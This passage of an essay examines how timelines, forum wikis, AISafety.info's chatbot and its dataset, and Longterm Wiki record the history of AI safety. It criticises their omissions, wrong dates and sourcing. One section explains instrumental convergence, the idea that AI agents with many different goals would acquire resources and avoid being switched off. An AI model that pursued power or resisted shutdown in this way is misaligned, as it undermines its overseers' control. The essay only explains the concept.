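The timeline's only row for May 30, 2023 records the launch of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. On the same day, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The statement has no row under any date and is also missing from the highlights for 2023.

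The usual bias towards easy events can't explain this omission, because the statement had a firm date, its own web page and worldwide press coverage, and it surely changed the debate. The footnotes suggest that the compilers simply forgot it. Twelve of the rows between February 24 and September 26, 2023 cite pages retrieved on a single day, May 17, 2024, and someone who covers seven months in a day, about a year late, will forget things. What they include also depends on where they look. The Apollo row has one source, the launch announcement on LessWrong, and 17 of the 28 rows for 2023 mention LessWrong in their text. The editors say that their timelines of organisations draw more on blogs and mailing lists than official histories do, and this timeline evidently does too.

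Readers are unlikely to notice an omission unless they already know the event, but they can sometimes catch a wrong date by checking the footnotes. The row on AI Safety Gridworlds is dated March 5, 2017, but one of its sources is a Bloomberg article from December 11, 2017, and DeepMind published the work that November. All three footnotes give March 5, 2020 as the retrieval date, so somebody probably entered the day and month they read the sources. The year's one piece of technical research is therefore dated three months before the preferences paper, though it came out five months after it.

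The MIRI timeline has a similar mistake. It dates Christiano's "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" to June 19, 2023, but he published it on that day in 2022, two weeks after the Yudkowsky essay it answers. The wrong date puts a year between the two essays, so they no longer look like an exchange.

### Adding what came later

The AI safety timeline's row for November 2006 first reports that Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias. Its second sentence adds that Yudkowsky's posts there "would form seed material for LessWrong". Someone recording events that month could have written the first sentence but not the second, because LessWrong did not exist until 2009.

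The American philosopher Arthur Danto invented such a witness, the Ideal Chronicler, in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). The Chronicler cannot write what Danto called *narrative sentences*, which describe an event by reference to a later one. His best-known example is that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, which nobody could have known in 1618. Danto thought that historians can't do without such sentences. So the description of an event is never quite finished, because later events may provide new ways to describe it.

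The wiki's rule about "would" calls for narrative sentences, and comparing two of the wiki's pages shows why the rule is useful. The MIRI timeline also has a row for Overcoming Bias. The row describes the blog's topics and readers but doesn't mention Yudkowsky or LessWrong, so a newcomer has to guess why the blog is included.

These sentences need their own evidence, which the editors admit is harder to find, because no single event prompts an article about how things turned out. According to the row on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper "would become a landmark in AI safety literature". The footnote for this claim quotes a remark in Larks's 2019 review that poor papers might improve the citation count of "Concrete Problems", which shows at most that people were citing it.

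A narrative sentence also reflects what its writer knew at the time, and the table rarely gives the year of writing. According to the row on the AI Alignment Newsletter, which began in April 2018, its team would grow to four people over the next two years. The writer evidently knew the newsletter's history up to 2020, but a reader in 2026 can't tell from this sentence whether it kept growing or stopped.

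### How a reviewer corrected the MIRI timeline

Vipul Naik reviewed the MIRI timeline on September 30, 2024, and again on December 8, both times after work by an editor called Hith. In the second review, he asked for a mention of ChatGPT. He posted his comments on the talk page, where any reader can see them. He wrote that many rows sounded like ChatGPT. He said they had a "triumphalist PR tone" in which things kept getting better, and they told readers that events were important without showing why. In most cases, he considered this a fault of tone, not substance.

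He also complained that a row on a 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and MIRI's staff singled out a plan for a "Persistent Problems Group", apparently just because it was the first of five points in MIRI's first answer. He thought too few rows reported how a project had turned out, and that the periods in the summary table overlapped so much that they made it harder to use. In both reviews he asked for written inclusion criteria.

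The January 2026 copy of the Timelines Wiki page shows that the editors had dealt with some of this. The page now mentions ChatGPT, has highlights for each year from 2013, and includes a row from December 2022 that Naik had asked them to copy from the AI safety timeline. But the Persistent Problems Group is still there, the periods still overlap, and there are no inclusion criteria. Many early rows still read like press releases. One describes MIRI's sponsorship of a transhumanist conference in Caracas in 2005 as "solidifying its role as a global leader" in AI safety, a field that barely existed at the time. Another, dated July 14, 2017 and given the event type "Outside Review", records the appearance of a timeline of MIRI on the timelines wiki and praises it for its insights.

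Naik had the impression that MIRI had lost influence in AI safety over the years and that the timeline didn't convey it. He allowed that he might be mistaken, and his most difficult question was how the page could show such a decline or convince him that there had been none. A table of events is poorly suited to this, because influence can fade without anything happening on a particular day, and an institute that few people listen to can still publish papers and hold workshops. Naik suggested a table of what Larks's annual reviews had said about MIRI, but he said those reviews cover only 2015 to 2021.

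More than a dozen rows from 2021 to 2024 now say that their subject had little influence or drew little attention. One essay has its influence "largely confined to existing followers", an article has "niche impact", and a strategy update "does not attract wider attention". Whoever wrote these rows replaced the boasting with equally routine put-downs. Most of the rows have a single footnote, which is hardly enough to show that a work was ignored.

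At least one of the put-downs is doubtful. In December 2022 MIRI's Rob Bensinger challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for aligning AI, and the MIRI timeline reports that no major public commitment from them resulted. But the AI safety timeline records that two DeepMind researchers published notes on their team's strategy on March 7, 2023, and that Anthropic set out its views on safety and its research priorities the next day. It is unclear whether the challenge prompted either publication, but someone who read only the MIRI timeline would think the companies had said nothing.

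A table at the bottom of the same page gives better evidence. It lists the number of Google Scholar results that mention MIRI by name, which was 29 for 2013, 128 for 2017 and 123 for 2023. MIRI's count stayed level for six years while other organisations multiplied, so its share of the field must have fallen, at least on this crude measure.

The number of rows that name MIRI in the AI safety timeline is a second measure, but it partly reflects the compilers' choice of events. It falls from 13 of the 70 rows for 2018 to 2020 to 3 of the 94 for 2021 to 2025. Nine of the 13 are about funding, and the compilers later stopped adding funding rows. Yudkowsky has three rows in 2023, for a podcast, an article in *Time* and a TED talk, but none of them mentions MIRI, his employer. A newcomer would see that he was becoming famous but could easily miss what was happening to the institute.

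### Keeping a timeline up to date

The count of rows per year in the AI safety timeline shows when the compilers were at work as well as when things happened.

| Year | Rows | Of these, funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 | 10 |
| 2020 | 24 | 9 |
| 2021 | 22 | 11 |
| 2022 | 28 | 9 |
| 2023 | 28 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |

(One further row covers the departures from OpenAI at the turn of 2020 to 2021.)

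The compilers evidently work on the page in bursts. The five rows for 2024 end in May, and the compilers retrieved the sources for them that July. They retrieved the sources for all eleven 2025 rows on June 2 and 3, 2025. The table has no rows for June through December 2024, although the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a much-disputed AI safety bill, that September. The Seoul summit of May 2024 has no row either, although according to the row on the 2025 Paris summit, safety advocates thought Paris was a step backward from Seoul. The highlights by year stop at 2023.

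The gap in funding is the most misleading one. The last funding row is from November 15, 2022, a few days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the staff of its Future Fund, which had paid for much AI safety work, resigned. The compilers stopped recording funding after that row, but anyone reading down the table would suppose that the field's money had disappeared with FTX. They warn that recent grants may be missing, but that warning was written for a short delay, and the gap is now three and a half years long. The footnote for Open Philanthropy's grants is also out of date. It gives May 16, 2020 as the retrieval date, but the compilers cite it for grants as late as March 2022.

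Moving the funding rows to a separate table, as the editors did with the Bitcoin versions, would help with this. The 60 funding rows make up about a fifth of the total. Without them, the main table would be well below the 300 rows at which the editors advise writers to consider stopping, which would leave room for the missing months. The new table could also give the date its coverage ends.

As of May 2026, the latest row is from May 28, 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI might cause a spike in unemployment. The row before it lists *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as "scheduled for release on September 16, 2025", and nobody has since added that it came out or how readers received it. The MIRI timeline is further behind, with rows ending in June 2024, and it lists the hiring of one programmer twice.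 In January 2026, four months after the book's publication, it still did not mention the book, even though MIRI is Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute.

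## Defining concepts and crediting founders on the LessWrong and EA Forum wikis

The two forum wikis organise history by concept rather than by date. A tag page names the person credited with an idea and lists posts about it, so it gives readers a short history of the idea even if it contains no dates.

### How users make a tag page

On LessWrong, any user can create a tag page, edit its definition and attach the tag to any post, including other people's. In the *Tagging FAQ*, the staff suggest that a topic deserves a tag once it has three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. They say the first sentence of a tag page should define the topic. They allow a more relaxed tone than Wikipedia's, because the audience is narrower and not everything has to be "really defensible".

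Tagging a post counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote for or against it, and votes from users with more *karma* (points earned when others like their posts and comments) carry more weight. The post keeps the tag as long as the sum of the votes is above zero. For example, if a user whose vote is worth three points tags a post, it takes three one-point votes against the tag to remove it. By default, the tag's page lists posts in order of these sums, so users with more karma have more influence over which posts belong to a concept and which come first. The staff can overrule the votes and have the final say on definitions.

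The EA Forum borrowed the system, with similar rules. Anyone with an account can edit, but administrators review new entries and only they can delete one. They also consider three existing posts enough for an entry, but ask for an encyclopedic tone without value judgments. Under a draft guideline, a post should get a tag if at least a paragraph or five sentences of the post or its comments are mainly about the topic.

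The revision history preserves earlier wordings of the definition and shows who changed them and when. Since LessWrong imported Arbital pages in 2025, its histories also show when users attached tags to posts.

The staff introduced tags to keep good old posts findable, but users can only tag posts on the forum itself. A journal article or a book can appear in the definition, under a heading such as "Resources", but it can't appear in the list below unless somebody writes a post that discusses or links to it. That list has titles, authors, dates and scores, and it looks a lot like a bibliography of the concept. A newcomer could easily conclude that the forum's members did most of the thinking, even when they didn't.

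### How the two wikis grew

LessWrong's first wiki on its own site replaced an earlier one hosted on Wikia. Under the announcement, *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*, one commenter complained that the wiki was almost all stubs. Another thought that if the posts were journal articles, the wiki ought to be the textbook. By September 2020 the wiki had grown, and LessWrong's staff imported 573 pages, totalling 266,000 words, into the forum's tagging system. Ruby, a member of the team, reviewed the old pages and decided what to do with each.

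According to LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, 76 pages became new tags and 111 merged with existing ones. The other 386 became "wiki-only" pages, which users can read but can't attach to posts. These included "Machine Ethics" and "History of AI Risk Thought", the summary of Muehlhauser's series that Timelines Wiki cites. "Roko's Basilisk", a notorious thought experiment from LessWrong itself, became a tag, so users could collect posts about it on its page, which they couldn't do for machine ethics, an academic field. The staff had practical reasons, such as avoiding confusion between similar tags, and a moderator can reverse any of these decisions by ticking a box. Still, the decisions put machine ethics at a disadvantage, as the summaries of the AI safety timeline did.

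The next large addition came from Arbital, a website whose makers had hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others wrote explanations of alignment there from about 2015 until the project ended in 2017. In early 2025 LessWrong's staff and MIRI moved the public pages to LessWrong. The staff estimated that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, nearly as much as the whole old wiki. They announced "a substantially higher bar" for edits to good Arbital pages written in a single author's voice. Anyone who wants to explain the topic differently can write a *lens*, an alternative version that appears as a tab on the same page.

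In LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the staff say they then picked about twenty of these pages to promote and ordered them by their own taste and the reactions of paid test readers. The index of concepts lists pages with more likes first, and one of the people who gave early likes acknowledged that much of the total came from two people.

The EA Forum's wiki had several predecessors. One moved from Wikia to a site called EA Hub, as described in *Announcing the new EA Wiki*. Another was EA Concepts, a set of articles that the Centre for Effective Altruism had stopped developing. Aaron Gertler of the Centre announced a new attempt in March 2021, in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*. Stafforini, who had a grant for the work, had started with about 150 one-sentence articles. Gertler hoped that some of the forum's hundreds of daily visitors would expand them, and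 in April he opened an "editing festival" with prizes.

In 2021, a definition on the EA Forum wiki was mostly one careful editor's view of what a term meant. Sempere (2021), in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, reported that the wiki had about 115,000 words by that September. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had contributed 18,000. Sempere also counted edits by some 140 people connected with the festival, and more than a hundred of them had made none. Stafforini had made 2,142, the researcher Michael Aird 734, and nobody else more than 49. Stafforini also spent about as many hours working on the wiki in a year as all its readers together spent reading it. He had helped commission the evaluation and reviewed it before publication, but the figures do not make the project look good.

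Both wikis are still in use in 2026, but users keep the lists of posts more current than the text above them. The EA Forum's procedure for proposing new entries was "mostly on hiatus" in May 2023, and in December 2025 its entry on MIRI still gave the institute's funding as of July 2022. Users were still adding new posts to the wiki's concepts in August 2026.

### Instrumental convergence on both wikis

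Both wikis have an entry on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* is a long essay from Arbital. It begins with a traveller who finds metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller doesn't know what the aliens were making, but can guess that somebody built the thing for a purpose, because moving energy efficiently is useful for so many purposes. The essay then makes the idea more exact. An agent with utility function U_k chooses, from all the policies Π open to it, the one with the highest expected utility:

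π_k = argmax_{π ∈ Π} E[U_k | π]

Some of the policies involve a strategy X, such as gathering resources, and the rest don't. X is convergent if π_k involves X for most goals that can be stated compactly. A rough version of the test is whether this holds for at least 90 percent of utility functions.

Two of the essay's caveats matter to its critics. An agent needn't value X for its own sake, just as people buy plane tickets without having a special drive to buy them. A defender of convergence also has to show that no policy without X would do better, not just that X beats doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets you there, but it isn't your best policy if someone else sells the ticket for $400.

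LessWrong's entry first credits Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, for "The Basic AI Drives", then Bostrom for "The Superintelligent Will", and it returns to both papers near the end. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* has only two sentences of explanation. Its reading list includes Wikipedia's article, Bostrom's paper (2012) and a 2013 post by Yudkowsky on MIRI's blog, but nothing by Omohundro. His papers from 2007 and 2008 are listed in a separate, linked entry, *Basic AI drive*. The editors evidently gave each man's term its own entry, but someone who reads only the entry on convergence will take Bostrom for the originator. Neither wiki traces the idea back further than Omohundro, so both omit the precursors in the early rows of the AI safety timeline.

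| | LessWrong, April 2026 | EA Forum, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher credited first | Omohundro | Bostrom |
| Posts under the tag | About 120 | 17 |
| First post in the list | A draft by J. Dmitri Gallow, 48 points | "There is only one goal or drive", 2 points |
| Post with most karma | Steven Byrnes on why worries about alignment seem alien to people, 362 points | "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not", 193 points |
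| Last edit to the text | February 19, 2025 | July 18, 2025 |
| Newest post | March 6, 2026 | August 17, 2026 |

The list of posts on the LessWrong page gives a different impression of who deserves credit than the text above it. At least 18 of the posts are by Alex Turner, a researcher who has tried to prove when the best policies for an agent involve seeking power. Omohundro appears in the title of one post, Stuart Armstrong's case study of his predictions, which has 11 points. Bostrom's paper has no post of its own, although there is one from a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*. A newcomer would reasonably think of instrumental convergence as Turner's subject. He has done a great deal of work on it, and some of his posts link to formal papers, but the list leaves out work that nobody has posted on LessWrong, so it can't show how large his share is.

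This page gives space to doubters, unlike Muehlhauser's list of early ideas. Gallow's draft "Instrumental Convergence?" is at the top, and further down are "Against Instrumental Convergence" and a question asking for the best arguments against the idea. The oldest post listed is a poor guide to the idea's origin, because it is a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that many charitable causes have a common interest in rationality.

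A post's position in the list is a poor guide to its reputation. Byrnes's post has by far the most karma but is more than eighty places down on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, a post with 2 points comes first and one with 193 comes fifth. This is partly by design, because relevance and karma are separate scores. But on a page with 17 posts, few people can have voted on relevance, and one enthusiastic user may be enough to put an obscure post at the top.

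### What the old versions show

LessWrong's revision history shows how the claims in the same entry changed. An early version used three imaginary superintelligences to test a strategy: one wanted paperclips, one wanted diamonds and one wanted a button to stay pressed. A later version added a fourth, which wanted a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. Without the fourth, a reader could think that only machines with pointless goals would grab resources. Another edit narrowed "most goals" to "most compactly describable goals". The EA Forum definition once called convergence an "alleged overlap" in goals and now calls it a "hypothesised" one, which sounds more neutral.

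The LessWrong entry contains a sentence from its time on Arbital stating that "as of 2016" machine learning algorithms did not seem advanced enough to show the predicted behaviour. Ten years later, nobody had updated or removed it, although the posts underneath went up to March 2026. The higher bar for editing a single author's pages probably contributed to this. It protects Yudkowsky's argument from being rewritten by a group of editors, but it also discourages people from correcting outdated claims.

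The sentence contains its own date, so a careful reader can allow for it. Citations of the page are more likely to mislead. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, lists the text as Yudkowsky (2025), *Instrumental Convergence*, which makes an essay written about a decade earlier look like a statement on the AI systems of 2025. Copies can also make one source look like three. The opening about the distant planet also appears in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, on a mirror of the old site, and in AI Alignment Forum's *Instrumental convergence*, on a sister site of LessWrong.

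### Who founded MIRI, and what for

The EA Forum's entry on MIRI names Yudkowsky and both Atkinses as founders. An older version of Wikipedia's article says that Yudkowsky founded the institute with funding from the Atkinses. Both can be accurate, because people who pay for a new organisation are often among its founders. But a newcomer who reads only the Wikipedia version would see the founding as Yudkowsky's work, supported by two donors, rather than as a joint project.

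The EA Forum's entry on MIRI opens with the institute's mission, which is to develop "formal tools" for designing and analysing general AI systems and so make them safer. This mission comes from a page that MIRI published in 2021. According to Timelines Wiki, the founders wanted to create a friendly, self-improving AI, but readers could easily assume they had the later mission in mind because the entry describes the founding next. If Naik is right that MIRI changed its focus around 2023, the mission in the entry is also out of date.

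For the founders' names, EA Forum's editors cite "About SIAI", a page by the institute itself, which they date to 2000. An earlier revision, however, gave the year as 2006 in the sentence and 2000 in the list of references. If the page is from 2000, it is a statement from the time of the founding. If it is from 2006, the staff were describing an event six years in the past, when the institute's aims were already shifting. The articles of incorporation or the first tax returns would be better evidence on both the founders and the purpose, and EA Forum's entry cites neither. Until someone compares the wikis with those papers, an entry could combine what they have:

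Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000, and the Atkinses provided funding. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's first purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Its work on formal tools for safety came later.

### When insiders cite one another

The EA Forum wiki recommends the MIRI timeline only as further reading and gives its sentence about the founders a separate footnote, so the recommendation is harmless. If an editor had copied the names from the timeline, the wiki page and the timeline would count as one source. Even if both sets of editors had used "About SIAI", their agreement would show that they had read that page correctly but would not confirm its accuracy.

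One person can likewise recommend the same source in several places. Stafforini's own online bibliography also lists Timelines Wiki's MIRI timeline. A newcomer who finds the timeline both there and on the EA Forum may think it is widely recommended, when both listings could come from Stafforini.

EA Forum's entry on LessWrong recommends "History of Less Wrong", from LessWrong's own wiki. That history is probably the best source for the dates of relaunches and software changes, which are hard to get from anyone but an insider. The EA Forum entry also reports that the quality of posts declined before the relaunch in 2017. Members who left might disagree about that with the members who stayed and wrote the history, so a reader should want to hear from both.

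The citations could also become circular. The EA Forum's reading list on instrumental convergence begins with Wikipedia, and the wiki's administrators hope their work will make it easier for effective altruist ideas to enter Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's editors took a claim from the forum and the forum's editors then cited Wikipedia for it, each page would seem to support the other. Wikipedia's rules against relying on user-written sites should prevent this, but not if a journalist repeats the forum's claim and Wikipedia cites the journalist. Readers can check by tracing each fact separately through the footnotes of both pages, since two pages can be independent on one point and share a source on another.

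### What the forums can do that Wikipedia can't

The forum wikis' edit histories are public, so anyone who disputes a definition can look up who wrote it and ask them about it on the same site. Wikipedia also has revision histories and user names, so these are reasons to trust the forum wikis more than an anonymous web page, but not more than Wikipedia.

Their main advantage is that they can cover subjects Wikipedia would reject. Wikipedia generally accepts an article only if independent sources have discussed its topic. Stafforini, who had edited Wikipedia for 17 years, first spent a few months trying to add effective altruist content there and was disappointed. He argued that the "hinge of history" (the idea that the present may be an unusually influential time) and "patient philanthropy" (saving money to give later) would both fail Wikipedia's standard, yet his readers needed entries on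 them. According to Gertler, Naik used to pay for Wikipedia articles on effective altruism, until moderators banned his top editor and stopped the whole effort.

An anonymous commenter on Gertler's announcement thought that Wikipedia's standard was about 90 percent a feature. The commenter argued that entries on topics that fail the standard are also the most likely to go out of date. The commenter also argued that writing for Wikipedia would have forced effective altruists to deal with opposing ideas, and that far more people would have been available to maintain the entries. The commenter, who had worked with an employer's internal wiki, warned that a wiki takes staff time to maintain for as long as it exists.

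The funding figures from 2022 support the warning about upkeep, but they support the argument about notability less well, because MIRI has a Wikipedia article and is the kind of subject the commenter expected to stay current. An obscure concept may need less upkeep than a well-known institute. The definition of instrumental convergence has needed little correction since 2016, apart from the sentence about the state of machine learning, whereas an institute's budget, staff and mission can change within a year.

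## Writing standard answers and compiling from earlier compilations

AISafety.info organises the field by question. Visitors click on a question to read a short answer, with related questions listed underneath. *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team's announcement from autumn 2023, describes the site as an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI, meaning risk on the scale of human extinction. The team wanted a single resource that would introduce newcomers to the ideas, respond to their objections and lead some of them into research. The site then had 280 answers, with hundreds more in draft, and was already getting about 20,000 visitors a month.

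### How the editors make an answer

Many of the questions were ones people had actually asked. The organisers of EA Forum threads for basic questions about AGI safety told participants that Robert Miles's volunteers would reuse what they posted. A member of the team also asked a LessWrong writer for permission to take over an existing list of questions and answers.

Volunteers draft answers, some of them at group events called write-a-thons. Before the launch, small teams of paid editors also spent two three-month periods improving and expanding the material. Each answer has an edit button that opens the Google document behind it, where any reader can leave comments and suggestions for the editors. In the launch announcement, readers were asked first to report errors of fact or logic, especially hard-to-spot ones, and then to point out missing information.

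The section for people new to AI safety began by saying that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable". One of the first readers to respond, who was not an expert, complained that it didn't explain what the systems were capable of or what kind of systems they were. The editors accepted the point but said they had to balance gaps in an explanation against its length.

AISafety.info was still running in 2026 as a project of the American nonprofit Ashgro. Its home page includes requests for donations, code and writing.

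### A dated dispute becomes a standing question

A timeline's compiler has to date each row, but an answer needs no date, and its editors can replace the text when they think of something better. An older version of AISafety.info's description of itself told readers that the site was about future systems "rather than systems that exist today (e.g., ChatGPT)". The newer version, *What is this site about?*, omits the reference to ChatGPT and adds that many smaller risks also matter. Both changes are reasonable, but a visitor who reads the new answer can't tell that the editors once thought they needed to say they didn't mean ChatGPT, which is a small piece of evidence about what newcomers were asking at the time.

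Anyone can look up such a change on the forum wikis. Google Docs shows version history only to people who can edit the document, so a reader who can only comment on an answer cannot see its earlier versions.

In a scratchpad in the working document for this answer, an editor of AISafety.info also plans a page on who writes the site, who funds it and how it started. The page would be "probably unlisted", with a link from the footer of the main page, so a newcomer who moves from one question to the next would be unlikely to come across it.

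AISafety.info's *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* is the question closest to asking where the concern came from. Its footnotes are mostly about prominent people who have expressed concern, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two DeepMind founders. One footnote mentions that Hinton raised the subject in his short speech at the Nobel prize ceremony. The editors thus support the answer with the standing of people who worry now, which is what a doubtful newcomer wants to know, but they don't say who worried first.

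The footnote on Legg shows what goes missing. The editors quote him calling superintelligence "something approaching absolute power" and AI "the number one risk for this century". Legg wrote the first phrase in his doctoral thesis in 2008. The second goes back to an interview on LessWrong in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. Someone who suspects that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful would care about those dates, because in 2008 Legg had no product to sell. A version that kept them would be hardly any longer:

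> In 2008 Shane Legg wrote in his thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. In 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

Disagreement gets less room. AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned*, the twelfth page in a series, states its conclusion in its title. Two of its twelve footnotes lead to well-known doubters: Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who called the worries "complete B.S." in October 2024, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group, who had called the threat overblown a year earlier. Both were taking part in a public argument with Hinton and others that went on for years, but on a page with this title their views appear as exceptions to a finding. Still, a newcomer who follows the footnotes will find critics.

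Another footnote on the same page cites OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, months before LeCun's remark. A reader who checks the source learns that the company made a large commitment to safety, but not that it dissolved the team.

The editors are open about wanting to answer objections, and they promise to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree. The format still puts the objector in the position of someone who hasn't yet heard the reply. A slide in *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a presentation on the project's chatbot, shows this attitude more plainly than the site does. It quotes a user called ArthurB, who offered $5,000 for a program that could talk LessWrong's visitors through their doubts,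 and described the job as "speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo". The bingo squares are objections that insiders have heard many times. Some objections deserve to be treated this way, but a person who treats them all this way will be slow to notice a new one.

### How the chatbot finds its sources

The chatbot uses *retrieval-augmented generation* to answer questions for which nobody has written an answer. Volunteers first collect a *corpus*, a body of texts on AI safety, and a program cuts each text into passages of a fixed size. Another program turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The database stores each vector with a link to the source.

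When a visitor types a question, the program turns it into a vector too and looks for the closest passages. Developers commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. The program then sends the best matches to a language model, along with the question and instructions on how to cite them, and the model writes an answer with links to the sources. Visitors can choose among three levels of difficulty, which change only the instructions. Below the answer, the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that already have human-written answers, which appear on a darker background to set them apart.

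How closely a passage matches a question in meaning is a poor guide to who said something first. If a newcomer asks who first warned about dangerous AI, Samuel Butler's 1863 essay would be a good source, but Butler could not have used the term "artificial intelligence" and didn't describe himself as the first to warn of anything. A modern summary would match the question much better. LessWrong's history of the subject, for example, opens with Butler as the first to raise it. The chatbot would therefore probably cite the summary and repeat any mistake in it. If nobody has added Butler's essay to the corpus, the chatbot can't quote him directly, however well it matches passages.

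The links let a reader check whether the model has reported a passage correctly, and the developers introduced them partly to reduce invented claims. But a reader who follows every link will still see only texts that somebody chose to collect.

### What the corpus contains

The chatbot's corpus, the *Alignment Research Dataset*, began as a research project. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) compiled it for *Researching Alignment Research*, to help young researchers enter a field whose ideas were spread across so many media that outsiders could hardly follow them. They used statistical methods to look for subfields in the existing literature, and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

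They had to decide what counted as alignment research before any program could analyse it. They also trained a classifier on their collection and showed that it could detect relevant articles they had not included. This helps catch oversights, but the classifier had learned relevance from their choices. If they had left out a whole tradition, such as machine ethics, the classifier would have been unlikely to detect it.

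Volunteers at AISafety.info later took over the dataset, favoured quality over quantity and set up a process to fetch new articles from selected sources. Their page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 entries. The sources include Arbital, the readings recommended for AGISF, the Alignment Newsletter, papers, videos, and selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. The volunteers also copy 17 blogs and websites in full, including those of MIRI, Yudkowsky, DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the 17 is known mainly for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe.

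The file sizes give a rough idea of how much text came from each source. In one version, posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum came to about 165 megabytes, research preprints to 117 and blogs to 56. Arbital's pages, which had such an effect on LessWrong's wiki, took up less than 4. The three forums, where insiders write for one another, therefore supplied about 40 percent more text than the preprints, though the files also contain titles, dates and other data. Size doesn't determine how often the chatbot cites a source.

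The volunteers warn that the LessWrong posts have too much "content on doom and existential risk". The warning is on a page for developers who might train a language model on the dataset. It applies equally to people who ask the chatbot a question, but they are much less likely to read that page.

The corpus also contains AISafety.info's own answers. When answering a newcomer, the chatbot can therefore cite the website they are already on, and the citation looks like any other. Similarly, if the chatbot and the AGISF course both point to an essay, one reason may be that the volunteers copied the course's reading list.

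Even the dataset's account of its own origin has a copying error. The citation requested on its page gives the title of the paper by Kirchner and colleagues as "Understanding AI alignment research: A Systematic Analysis", which is wrong, although the link beside it leads to the right paper. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post about a database that an AI model helped to compile, reports using the Alignment Research Dataset as a "jumping off point" for adding forum posts and blogs. If the database keeps the dataset's list of sources, decisions by a few volunteers will affect a second reference work, which the post's title suggests is complete.

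### A history compiled with AI

Longterm Wiki appeared in 2025. Its creator used AI to produce much of the material and called the wiki early and experimental, something between an official wiki and a personal project. The site's planning documents include a study of lessons from Arbital, Stampy and the EA Forum's wiki, so these earlier works served as models. The site also stores a copy of AISafety.info's home page.

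Unlike most of the works discussed so far, it has a page that is presented as a history. *History of AI Safety* starts with Turing in 1950, is divided into eras and draws lessons. The first lesson is that "early voices were correct but premature". A table of events can't show that they were correct, because the catastrophe they warned of hasn't happened. The table for the 1970s to 1990s includes Asimov's robot stories, which date from 1942 to 1950.

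An unsourced row in the same history reads "Amodei siblings leave OpenAI", gives the year as 2017, and adds that they began planning Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's longer page on the period, *Deep Learning Revolution (2012-2020)*, dates the departure to 2019–2020. It lists the Amodeis' supposed grievances, such as OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and mentions about two years of quiet preparation, but it cites no document or witness for either.

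The wiki has no further sources on this, so a reader has to look elsewhere. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure at the end of December 2020, and Timelines Wiki has a row on departures from OpenAI around the same time. The siblings cannot both have left in 2017, because Daniela Amodei only joined OpenAI in 2018. A 2017 departure would also have come before the 2019 partnership with Microsoft, which is one of the main things they are supposed to have objected to.

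The longer page shows other signs that it was compiled without much checking. It dates the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2017, a year late. It also says that "Coefficient Giving" began making major grants that year, but Open Philanthropy took this name only in November 2025, and a newcomer may think these were two different funders. A box of key links lists an "official website" for the deep learning revolution, but the site belongs to a publisher of articles on data management. Presumably a template had a space for a website that had to be filled.

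Longterm Wiki publishes a quality score for each page, which none of the older works does. This page gets 44 out of 100, labelled "adequate", and 12 out of 15 for structure. The two problems listed under the scores are that one link could use a different format and that the page may be *underrated* by 36 points, because its structure suggests a score of 80. A program can evidently check structure, and the page is full of tables, headings and precise figures. Neither warning concerns the dates. A careful reader would do well to give more weight to the 44 than to the 80.

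The scores also apply to one page at a time, so they can't show that two pages disagree. The history with the year 2017 and the page with 2019–2020 are in different editions of the wiki, at different web addresses, and both are still online. If someone asks when the Amodeis left OpenAI, a chatbot that searches by closeness of meaning could easily find the 2017 row first, because that row contains little besides their departure.

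## Choosing the readings for an introductory course

The organisers of AGISF, the introductory course from Cambridge, can assign only a few dozen texts, so they have to be far more selective than someone compiling a wiki or a timeline.

### From a reading group to a course

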